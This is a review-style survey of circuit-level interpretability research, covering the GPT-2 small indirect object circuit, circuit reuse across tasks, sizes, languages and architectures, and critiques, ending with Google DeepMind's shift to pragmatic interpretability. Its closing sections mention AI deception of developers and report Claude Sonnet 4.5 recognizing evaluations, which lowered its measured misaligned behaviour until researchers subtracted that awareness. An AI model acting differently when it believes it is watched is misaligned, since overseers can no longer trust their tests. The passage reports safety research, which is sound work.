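Instability in practice is weaker evidence of alternative circuits than this example might suggest. Méloux and colleagues point out that circuits can also change because the sample is small or the scores are noisy, and CEAP's improvement shows that scoring caused some of the instability. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits from resampled prompts sometimes clustered around several values. This would happen if the search switched between a few alternatives, but a few borderline edges could produce the same pattern.

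### A stable core?

The Jaccard index gives every edge the same weight, so it can make two circuits look unrelated even when they share the most important edges. Suppose two circuits have 50 edges each and share ten, and those ten carry 90 per cent of the effect in both. Their Jaccard index is 10/90, or 0.11, but weighting the edges by effect raises it to 90/110, or 0.82. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that circuits may have a stable core of this kind while their other edges vary, but they did not test for one.

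Certified circuits offer some support for a stable core, since the edges that searches on GPT-2 small consistently selected were enough to do the tasks. But Anani and colleagues' main comparison of circuits rediscovered on shifted data used image models, so it doesn't show that the same core would reappear in GPT-2 small when the data shifts. The indirect object circuit provides better evidence, because Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching search on prompts with extra mentions of a name and found the same heads in the same roles.

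A related reply is that different circuits may carry out the same computation. Mahale cites a 2026 study by Bayat Makou and colleagues that found this when the input statistics changed but the task did not. If this were generally true, the circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. In Mahale's data, the same prompts were easy or hard for different circuits barely more often than the circuits' accuracy alone would produce, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so little agreement was possible among them, but kappa also stayed below 0.05 among the largest, which were right on about 95 per cent of prompts.

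The evidence for a stable core is therefore strongest for a few heads on closely related prompts. The clearest evidence against a core shared by every wording of a task is that the two groups of circuits for subject-verb agreement had almost no edges in common.

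## Whether circuits recur across tasks, model sizes and model families

A few heads in GPT-2 small keep their roles when the wording of the indirect object task changes slightly. It is less clear whether circuits recur beyond one task and one model, partly because researchers mean three different things by this, and each requires separate evidence. The first is that the same heads serve other tasks in the same model. The second is that another model uses the same algorithm with different heads. The third is that methods that worked on small models also work on large ones, whatever they find there.

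### Two tasks that share most of their heads

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared indirect object identification with a task about coloured objects. After one worked example, the model reads something like "On the table there is a red cup, a green pen and a black ball. What color is the cup?" and should answer "Red". GPT-2 small does this poorly, so the researchers used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They first repeated the 2022 study's path patching on the larger model and found the same classes of heads.

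Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it. The circuits do this in three steps, and only the middle step differs.

| Step | Indirect objects | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | Duplicate token and induction heads link the second "John" to the first | Mostly the same heads link the second "cup" to the first |
| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads steer them away from "John" | Content gatherer heads steer them towards the colour of the cup |
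| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Mary" | Mostly the same mover heads copy "red" |

To test the content gatherer heads, the researchers stopped them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 per cent.

Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2 per cent of heads at each stage of path patching. The circuits for the two tasks contained 32 different heads in total, and 25 of them (78 per cent) were in both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and a negative mover head were only in the indirect objects circuit, and three content gatherer heads were only in the coloured objects circuit. The researchers chose the coloured objects task because it seemed to need a similar strategy, so this overlap may not be typical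 of other pairs of tasks.

### Supplying the missing signal

GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours on the table, but chose a wrong one about half the time. The inhibition heads were active in this task too, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example, so they did not help the model choose. If the mover heads respond to the inhibition heads in the same way in both tasks, making the inhibition heads attend to the wrong colours should improve the answers.

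Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention on all four heads caused no new mistakes. However, some of the gain would be expected even if the tasks shared no circuit. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whichever token it attends to, so making it attend to wrong answers is bound to help.

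The inhibition heads provide better evidence because they act mainly through the mover heads. After the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and raised the logit of the right one about three times as much as before. One inhibition head also lowers logits directly, but the researchers found this effect too small to explain the improvement. This is good evidence that the connection between inhibition and mover heads works in both tasks. The intervention is not a practical repair, since the experimenter has to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend.

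### Tasks with less in common

Merullo and colleagues also traced the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 medium. Only 3 of the circuit's 18 components were in the indirect object circuit, and 4 were in the coloured objects circuit. These counts understate the overlap, because only the 9 attention heads could have matched. The remaining 9 components are MLPs, which the researchers did not test when they traced the other two circuits.

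The three heads that greater-than shares with the indirect object task are induction heads. In "from the year 1732 to the year 17", the second "17" repeats the first, and an induction head attends to the "32" that followed the first. The published lists for both circuits in GPT-2 small include induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, although the paper says the circuits have essentially no heads in common. The main difference between the circuits is that greater-than relies on MLPs rather than copying to produce its answer.

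The circuit for recalling capital cities partly overlaps with the indirect object and coloured objects circuits. For prompts such as "The capital of France is", early MLPs add information at the position of "France", and heads in later layers move the city's name to the final position. Four of the circuit's seven heads are also mover heads in the other two circuits. Counting MLPs, it has 16 components, so a quarter of it is shared.

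Other small circuits in GPT-2 small show a similar mixture. Mathwin and colleagues found four heads for gendered pronouns, but only head 9.7 is also in the indirect object circuit, as a backup name mover. Lan and colleagues' circuit for continuing series overlaps more with the greater-than circuit, and successor heads also work on several kinds of series. Heads that detect repetition or copy a word therefore seem to appear in quite different tasks, while components that handle number order appear in tasks about ordered things. Researchers have compared too few tasks to know how general this is.

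Counting shared heads also becomes less informative in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect object and coloured objects tasks by taking the ten heads with the largest direct effects in each. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of GPT-2 XL's top ten indirect object heads (four mover heads and one negative mover head) behaved the same way on coloured objects, though they mattered less there. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks can use different heads of the same kind.

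### Pythia models during training

The algorithm a model uses might change during training and differ with the model's size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) studied both possibilities in Pythia, a family of language models, each released with 154 saved versions from different points in training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced circuits for indirect objects, greater-than, gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion training tokens. For each saved version, they used EAP-IG to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

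Models of different sizes learned the tasks after training on similar amounts of text. In most of them, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models' improvement at identifying indirect objects. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the task, larger models learned no faster.

Individual heads kept changing roles long after the model had learned the task. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost that role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 became better at it. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout.

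To find out whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues followed three steps of the indirect object circuit:

- name movers and copy suppression heads act on the logits
- S-inhibition heads act on the name movers
- induction and duplicate token heads act on the S-inhibition heads

For each step, they used path patching to calculate

share explained = effect of the expected kind of head / effect of all heads that could act at that step

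Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly level and did not change suddenly when individual heads swapped roles. They were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that act on the logits. This held for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters; the smallest model, which was below this range, never learned the task. The circuits differed slightly between sizes. For example, the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads.

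The criteria for classifying heads were lenient. A head that affected the logits counted as a name mover if its copy score was above 10 per cent, whereas the three name movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95 per cent. A share just above 50 per cent also means that other heads may do something else. The study is good evidence that the same broad steps persist, but weaker evidence that each step works in exactly the same way.

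Circuits in larger models tended to have more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for the pronoun task to 0.9 for the greater-than task. Circuits in larger models also tended to keep more of their components from one checkpoint to the next, although the pronoun circuit could still change considerably late in training.

All Pythia models share an architecture and training data, which may be why they converge on similar solutions. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of algorithms.

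### English, Chinese and other languages

Comparing models trained on different languages is a stricter test, because the models have not learned from the same text. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model of the same size and architecture. They translated the indirect object prompts into Chinese and traced the circuit in each model with path patching. Both circuits perform the same main steps with the same main classes of heads.

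This is stronger evidence for a common algorithm than the agreement among Pythia models, although the translated prompts keep the sentence structure of the English ones. The Chinese model was also less accurate, scoring the right name above the wrong one on 84.5 per cent of prompts, compared with 99.5 per cent for GPT-2 small.

The models differ most clearly in which name their heads suppress. In GPT-2 small, these heads lower the logit of the correct name, "Mary". The Chinese model has a head that lowers the logit of the repeated name, "John", which helps with the task. GPT-2 medium's negative mover head and the copy suppression heads in Pythia also suppress the repeated name. Tigges and colleagues suggest that earlier layers already predict both names strongly, and that these heads then suppress the one repeated most. Copy suppression can therefore help one model and hinder another on the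 same prompt, depending on which names the earlier layers predict.

Zhang and colleagues also studied BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They measured how often each head was important on 50 English and 50 Chinese prompts, and the frequencies for the two languages had a correlation of 0.72. To see how much of this came from heads that are important on almost any text, they compared the English prompts with an unrelated English past-tense task. The correlation was still 0.48, so a good part of the overlap between languages may not be specific to indirect objects.

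The past tense task involves different grammar in the two languages, since English changes "walk" to "walked" while Chinese leaves the verb as it is. In Qwen2-0.5B, another multilingual model, a head that copies the verb was often active in both languages. A head that promotes past tense forms was frequently active only in English, and the MLPs added the ending only in English.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares circuits for subject-verb agreement across 29 languages and five model families. It reports that multilingual models often reuse part of the circuit across languages. The important attention heads were much more alike when both languages mark agreement on the verb than when one does not. Models thus seem to share components between languages that require the same grammatical operation, but not to use one circuit for every language.

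### A model without attention heads

Mamba is a recurrent model, so it has no attention heads to compare with those in GPT-2. Each layer first mixes every token with its nearest predecessors, a step called a convolution. It then carries information along the text in a hidden state, which in simplified form follows the rule

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

where x_t is the input at position t, and A_t and B_t determine how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new input to add. A transformer head can look back at any earlier token directly, while Mamba has to keep the name in its state until it needs it.

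In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso examined a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. They mainly used a three-name version of the task, in which two people give something to the third. The model chose the right name about 96 per cent of the time.

The researchers looked for the layers that must move information between positions. They blocked this movement in every layer, then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layer 39 was necessary for every combination of template and corruption they tested. Patching its convolution showed that the layer shifts information about each name one position forward, which they could not explain.

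They could also change the answer by editing the input to layer 39's hidden state, subtracting the average activation for one name and adding the average for another. This produced the intended answer more than 95 per cent of the time. The averages for the three names in the opening sentence were interchangeable, but averages for repeated names were much less compatible with them. Some earlier layer must therefore mark a name as repeated, or at least as belonging to the second part of the prompt.

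Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not find out how earlier layers do this or how later layers turn the result into an answer. Their work shows that patching, ACDC and edge attribution patching can find important parts of a model with a very different architecture, but it does not show that Mamba uses the same algorithm as GPT-2 small, since no counterpart to the S-inhibition heads has been identified. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports a similar bottleneck for induction in Mamba, where path patching had by far its largest effect on the hidden state of layer 17.

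### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

The largest early test of these methods involved Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions on subjects such as sociology. The model has to work out which answer is right and then output its letter, and the researchers focused on the second step.

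A smaller model would not have been suitable. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chose the right letter on only 26 per cent of questions, about chance, compared with 68 per cent for the large version. The small version's score rose to 32 per cent when the researchers tested it on the text of the answers instead of the letters, so it apparently had some of the knowledge but could not use it to choose the right letter.

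Lieberum and colleagues began with a version of the logit lens, calculating how much each component directly raises the correct letter's logit relative to those of the other three. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a question with a different answer, the model mostly behaved as if it were answering that question.

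These components include "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it, much as name movers copy a name. An earlier head, 24.18, moves information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where it determines which letter the correct letter heads attend to. Merullo and colleagues named the content gatherer heads in GPT-2 medium after heads with this role in Chinchilla.

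The researchers then asked what information the correct letter heads match. They reduced the heads' queries, keys and values to three dimensions each without losing performance on ordinary questions. They then altered the prompts and found that the queries and keys partly represent an item's position in a list, such as "third item". If the third answer is right, the head attends to the third label and copies "C".

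This explanation worked less well when the labels were random letters instead of A to D, so the heads must also use other information, perhaps about the letters themselves. In the patching experiments, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, possibly because later parts of the model compensate. Lieberum and colleagues did not investigate how Chinchilla identifies the right answer or examine the MLPs closely. The methods therefore scaled well enough to locate the last part of a circuit in a large model, but left most of the earlier computation unexplained.

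### Learned features or sparse weights

Whole attention heads may be poor units for explaining what a model computes, because one head can have several unrelated roles. To get around this problem, researchers have since tried describing existing models in terms of learned features and training new models whose parts are simpler from the start.

Anthropic's circuit tracing still describes a model's computation as a graph, but the nodes are learned features instead of heads and MLPs. This makes it possible to read parts of the computation in models much larger than GPT-2 small, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out that such methods hide complicated computations, which researchers only partly understand, when they learn features. The resulting circuit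 may therefore reflect the choice of features as well as the model's own mechanism.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron therefore has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many components.

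The researchers used a method close to the earlier ones, but the nodes were single neurons or channels rather than whole heads, and the edges were individual weights. They chose 20 simple tasks in Python code, each with two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that did each task well under mean ablation. At the same performance, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the restriction) that predicted text equally well. Removing the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

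One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that a quotation mark is there, and the other whether it is single or double.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.
3. The copied signal raises the logit of the matching mark.

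Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages them over the whole text to measure how deeply the list is nested. A later head then applies a threshold to this average to identify nested lists. The researchers realized that this method should fail on long lists, where the same number of brackets gives a lower average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for a single bracket among 10.

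The researchers used the circuit to predict that the full sparse model would fail on longer nested lists, and it did. This successful prediction is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score. Dense models of similar ability also failed, which suggests, but does not establish, that they use a similar average.

Gao and colleagues explained only three of the 20 tasks by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The smaller circuits on the other tasks may be easier to understand, but their size alone doesn't show this. Even in the string circuit, some nodes also responded to other things in ordinary code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further by testing explanations of single weights, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted, far more than in dense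 models such as Pythia-70m.

Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. Larger sparse models improved the tradeoff between performance and circuit size, but the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To explain existing models, they also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with layers that translate between the two sets of activations. They describe these results as preliminary, so the most completely explained circuits still come from models designed to be interpretable.

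## Why these models and tasks were chosen, and what critics objected

GPT-2 small was three years old when Wang and colleagues published the indirect object circuit in 2022, and they noted that the most advanced language models were already orders of magnitude larger. But GPT-2 small suited their experiments, and the code, tutorials and training programmes that followed gave newcomers more reasons to use it. Critics have asked whether findings from such convenient cases are of much use outside the field, and some of the researchers now partly share this doubt.

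### Between toy models and large ones

According to Wang and colleagues, most earlier studies either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated ones in larger models only broadly. GPT-2 small lay in between. It was trained on ordinary text, so any circuit in it had to work alongside everything else the model does, but it was small enough for researchers to test every attention head. Circuits in toy transformers have fewer other behaviours to work alongside, but they can be explained more completely. In the modular addition network, for example, researchers could check every possible input.

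Hanna and colleagues also chose GPT-2 small for its size, because path patching can take a lot of computation. To find the components that act directly on the output, they patched each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately. Even on a reduced set of 490 prompts, this first step requires more than 76,000 patched runs. Their final experiments took less than 24 hours in total on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The same first step in Chinchilla, which has 5,200 heads and MLPs, would take roughly 19,000 times as much computation if the computation per run grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

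### Shared code and training programmes

Wang and colleagues released the code for all their experiments in Redwood's Easy-Transformer repository, which built on a library by Neel Nanda that he later renamed TransformerLens. TransformerLens lets a researcher load a model such as GPT-2 small, record its internal activations and change them during a run. Its main tutorial uses the indirect object task as its example and opens in Google Colab, which runs code on Google's computers through a web browser, so a beginner does not need a GPU.

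Heimersheim and Janiak say they could not have done their docstring study without TransformerLens. They carried it out in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Their mentor, Nanda, supplied the toy models and a published list of open problems that inspired their search for a task.

Hanna and Liu worked on the greater-than study in REMIX, a programme that Redwood Research ran in the winter of 2022–23 so that many researchers could explain model behaviours in parallel. Redwood offered participants its own library for specifying complicated experiments quickly. It also argued that the field was unusual because controlled experiments were relatively easy, yet researchers still knew little about the internal structure of neural networks. Hanna and colleagues used a library called rust-circuit, so the convenience of TransformerLens cannot fully explain why so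 much work focused on GPT-2 small.

Personal connections also played a part. Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the indirect object paper, supervised the greater-than study. Arthur Conmy, another co-author, led the work on automated search and supervised Gould, Ho and colleagues on a study of how the model handles time. *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small* found that two attention heads are mostly responsible for the model completing "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday".

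There were also few other circuits to build on. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the indirect object circuit "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Anyone who started with GPT-2 small after that had working code, prompts and a list of heads to compare results with. The blogger ronakrm tested the model on every possible prompt with one name order. He or she first drafted that study for an application to MATS, and joked about continuing the trend of following up on the indirect object paper.

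### Tasks that fit the method

The method limits the choice of task as well as the choice of model. In an appendix for readers who want to apply path patching to other problems, Hanna and colleagues list several conditions:

- Each prompt needs a clear set of right and wrong answers, and the model has to answer in a single forward pass.
- The model should already be able to do the task, or at least behave consistently on it. Otherwise there may be no circuit to find.
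- Each prompt needs a corrupted partner of the same length that differs in only one or two tokens and has a different right answer.
- The metric should register small shifts from one answer towards the other, which accuracy does not.

For example, to test recall of capital cities, "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of" make a good pair of prompts, and the metric can be the probability of "France" minus that of "Italy". "Paris is in" would be a worse prompt because it doesn't make clear which fact the model should recall.

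These conditions exclude much of what people use language models for, such as writing a paragraph, which takes many forward passes and has no fixed set of right answers. Hanna and colleagues also warn that in a complex task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a model may use different circuits for different questions.

Redwood's researchers had similar criteria when they asked the public for more behaviours to study, in a call for heuristics in GPT-2 small published before the indirect object paper. A behaviour had to occur in the training data, follow a simple rule and be something GPT-2 small could do, though not necessarily in every case. Forming acronyms was one of the best examples. After "Big Government Agency (", the model writes "BGA", and a simple text search can find such cases in the training data. The indirect object task was less suitable because no simple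 search can find all its cases.

The researchers were less interested in close variations of known examples, though much of the later work consisted of them. Some of that work was valuable. Nainani and colleagues, for instance, repeated the second name and found that isolating the indirect object circuit removes evidence for the wrong answer.

### Are the explained behaviours typical?

Wang and colleagues chose the indirect object task partly because a simple algorithm can solve it. Redwood's researchers called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the paper, suspected that such tasks are exceptions and that models mostly rely on huge numbers of correlations and heuristics. When the team studied how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found many small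 effects instead of a compact circuit.

Researchers later found heuristics in Llama 3 8B and Othello-GPT, which gives some support to the worry that compact circuits are rare, but two cases are not enough to establish it.

Wang and colleagues defend narrow tasks by comparing them to model organisms in biology. A geneticist who studies fruit flies picks a convenient species and expects some discoveries to apply to others. Similarly, they argue, a detailed study of one task in one model can reveal phenomena that occur more widely.

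Other researchers have found several of the phenomena seen in GPT-2 small in other models, including self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model and copy suppression in Pythia models. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found also transferred to GPT-2 medium better than their preliminary look at that model suggested. They had found that some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer did not attend to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour. When Merullo and colleagues later traced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, they found the same classes of heads as in GPT-2 small.

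But the comparison does not answer Shlegeris's concern. If researchers select behaviours that seem to follow a simple rule, no number of successes will show how often models follow simple rules. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose behaviours without first checking whether these look easy to explain, and report the failures too.

### What the explanations are good for

Another objection is that the explanations have little practical use. Räuker and colleagues argued in 2022 that one way to evaluate interpretability research is to use its results for something else. Wang and colleagues cite this argument as the reason for their test with misleading sentences. One member of the team thought of suitable sentences in about an hour, which suggests the circuit was a helpful guide, though perhaps not a necessary one.

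Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, sees interpretability mainly as a way to find and fix bugs in models. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said he puts less emphasis on basic discoveries about networks, though he accepted that they are useful too, since exploratory work often helps engineers indirectly. By his standard, a circuit is most valuable if it leads to a repair. Among these studies, Merullo and colleagues' experiment with coloured objects came closest, but it was not a practical repair.

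The studies have been more useful for improving methods. In an early version of their work, Wang and colleagues took the averages for mean ablation from the indirect object prompts themselves, so ablating the duplicate token and induction heads seemed to have little effect. Others can now avoid this mistake, and later work on self-repair and on patching single directions has led to similar warnings. But most of these lessons help interpretability researchers, so they are only a partial reply to critics who want results outside the field.

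Newcomers have also learned to do research through these studies. Heimersheim went on to write a guide to patching with Nanda, and Hanna helped develop a better search method and test circuits in larger models. This is good evidence that small, well-documented tasks teach people to do this kind of research, but not that the research is worth doing, because people can be well trained in methods that have little use.

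Other critics, including Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and, in 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, doubt that the work offers a clear route to making advanced AI safe. Redwood had hoped that the techniques, once mature, could distinguish between two systems that behave equally well in training, one for the right reasons and the other because it is deceiving its developers. None of the tasks in GPT-2 small involves anything like deception. This gap is harder to close because the tasks require a single answer in one forward pass, while a deceptive plan might extend over a long conversation or many actions.

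The critics and the researchers overlap. Wang and colleagues thank Casper and Hendrycks for feedback on the indirect object paper, and cite earlier work by Hendrycks for the view that interpretability is critical to using advanced systems safely. Casper also co-wrote the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with Conmy, Heimersheim and Nanda.

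### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda later led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which in 2025 gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, its own and others'. The team also found that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and actions in complex environments. The paper lists self-repair as one obstacle, saying that it prevents researchers from getting clean information from causal interventions.

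The team presents Anthropic's work on testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example for future research to follow. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers found a direction in the activations that represents this awareness and subtracted it, which raised the rate to about 8 per cent. They needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find the direction, and they understood little of the model's other computation. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, uses the same case to argue that interpretability researchers should test their work on concrete tasks connected to safety.

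The team calls these proxy tasks because they stand in for problems with future models that nobody can study yet. It regrets not using them earlier, when it was researching sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it tried to make the autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately with few active features, but it was unclear how useful any given improvement was. The team learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction mostly proved false.

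A proxy task can also test understanding directly. Google DeepMind's examples include falsifiable predictions and handmade adversarial prompts. Some circuit results would qualify, including Wang and colleagues' misleading sentences and Gao and colleagues' prediction that their sparse model fails on long nested lists. However, the DeepMind team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and using more complex ones only if those fail. The misleading sentences would be weak support for circuit analysis under this rule, because trial and error could also have produced them.

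The argument depends partly on the team's priorities. The team wants research to produce useful results within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five. It considers ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not argue that it should stop, but thinks an additional researcher is likely to achieve more with the pragmatic approach. The podcast 80,000 Hours describes Nanda's change of view in similar terms. He still considers the field very useful, but in a different way than he first expected, and sees a risk that people will rely on it too much.

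An Alignment Forum commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin, the commenter argued, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. This is a fair warning against judging basic research only by its expected uses, but both examples are successes, so they do not show how many equally open-ended projects failed.

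Google DeepMind's team leaves some room for curiosity-driven research. It recommends exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that can test the result. If researchers find no such task, the team recommends moving on to another approach. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI still pursue the older goal of more complete explanations by training sparse models.
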